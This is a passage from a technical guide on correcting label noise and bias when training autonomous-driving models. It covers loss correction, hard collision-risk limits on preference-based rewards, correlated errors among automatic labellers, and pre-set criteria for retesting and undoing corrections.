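Another approach is to build known error rates into the loss, which *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) calls objective function correction. If annotators miss 60% of these pedestrians and never label anything else as a pedestrian, the developer can multiply the model's predicted probability of a pedestrian by 0.4 before the loss compares it with the labels. The table shows the confidence each method would ideally reach.

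| Pedestrians missed | Ordinary logarithmic loss | Absolute error | Logarithmic loss with the correct miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 100% |

Training with absolute error works well when most labels are right, but it worsens the bias when most are wrong. It also turns a genuine 73–27 split into complete confidence. Correcting the loss can work even when most labels are wrong, but only if the developer knows the miss rate. Assuming a miss rate of 40% when it is actually 60% would leave the model at 67% confidence.

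In practice, a flexible network may still memorise wrong labels. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026), accuracy with two noise-tolerant losses rose quickly early in training, then levelled off or fell under several noise conditions. A developer should therefore use independently checked labels to compare versions of the model from different stages of training, because the last version may not be the best.

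### Limits that preferences cannot override

Better labels still express what people prefer, and some preferences should not affect how much danger a car accepts. Suppose a reward model gives one extra point to a faster path that raises the probability of a collision by 1 in 10,000. A collision penalty of 1,000 points subtracts only 0.1 points on average, so the car still takes the faster path. A hard limit on estimated collision risk would remove any path that exceeded it before the reward model ranked the rest.

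*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a compromise. Its controller minimises the total over time of

λ_p J_p + λ_s J_TTC

where J_p reflects the passenger's preferences and J_TTC the collision risk. Learning changes the weights inside J_p but leaves λ_p and λ_s fixed, so a passenger's feedback cannot directly reduce the weight on collision risk. It can still change which paths have a low total cost, so a large enough gain in J_p might outweigh a small increase in risk. The system also has a separate safety supervisor.

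Developers can also build safety into the training pairs. *DriveDPO* (2025) reports that preference pairs in which the rejected path was human-like but unsafe made the planner significantly safer than simpler pairs did. A second way of choosing the rejected path helped slightly less.

Any such limit depends on what the software can detect. A collision penalty has no effect if the perception system misses the pedestrian, and a stop-line rule fails if the line is missing from the map. The developer still has to correct the object labels and maps that these checks rely on.

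### How a correction can add bias

A correction can discard the answers of a minority who were right. A is the obvious example, and the valid boxes lost in re-annotation are another. When Penquitt and colleagues restored those boxes, the share of missing objects fell from 11.6% to 10.6% in KITTI and from 3.8% to 2.8% in Cityscapes. A developer should keep every original label and have specialists review a random sample of the answers that the correction overruled.

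Known-answer clips can make annotators look more accurate than they are if annotators learn to recognise them or if the clips are easier than ordinary work. The developer can also overfit to these clips by trying many weightings and keeping the one that scores best. It helps to fit the correction on one set of clips and check it on another, and to replace some of the clips regularly.

Automatic labelling avoids some human biases but introduces others. *MILD* (2026), a system for communication between cars and their drivers, generates its preference pairs from automatic checks of safety and other constraints, without human comparisons. People still decided what counts as good when they wrote those checks, and their mistakes carry over into the labels.

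Using several models does not guarantee independent opinions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models on numerical estimation questions. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, with correlations of about 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the effect of outliers. Errors were not noticeably more alike among models from the same family, so choosing models from different companies may not solve the problem. The questions were not about driving, but a developer can run the same test on clips with known answers.

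As with human annotators, a test set labelled by the same automatic labeller as the training data will hide that labeller's errors. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own test labels and checks them with a model from a different family. The two labellers agreed on 96.5% of 1,065 items. This is reassuring, but models often share errors, so it does not show that 96.5% of the labels were correct.

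### Retesting, and when to undo a correction

The retest needs clips that were not used to find the skew, estimate the correction or choose its settings. The developer trains several models with the correction and several without, keeps everything else the same, and runs them all through the held-out audit and the same closed-loop scenes.

The changed labels are also worth checking directly. Suppose a correction changes 2,000 labels, and specialists review 200 of them without knowing which label is new. They prefer the new label for 150 clips and the old one for 50. The correction helps on average, but if 30 of those 50 clips show a pedestrian close to the car, the developer should restore the old labels for such scenes until someone has checked each one.

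The developer should write down the conditions for undoing a correction before seeing the results.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The fault does not shrink by the amount set in advance | Undo the correction and look for another cause |
| The fault shrinks, but collisions or traffic violations exceed their limits | Undo it, even if the overall score rises |
| The gain appears only on the clips used to fit the correction | Discard it and start again with fresh known-answer clips |
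| Specialists usually prefer the overruled answer in one kind of scene | Restore the original labels for that kind of scene |
| The guideline, labelling tool or annotators change | Suspend the correction for new labels and estimate it again |

Undoing a correction is easy only if the developer has stored it separately from the original labels and recorded which model versions were trained on it. Even a successful correction can become harmful later. If annotators mark following gaps 0.3 seconds too short, adding 0.3 seconds to their labels brings the average to the intended 2.0 seconds. Once the annotators have been retrained to mark gaps accurately, the same adjustment would teach the model to follow at 2.3 seconds.
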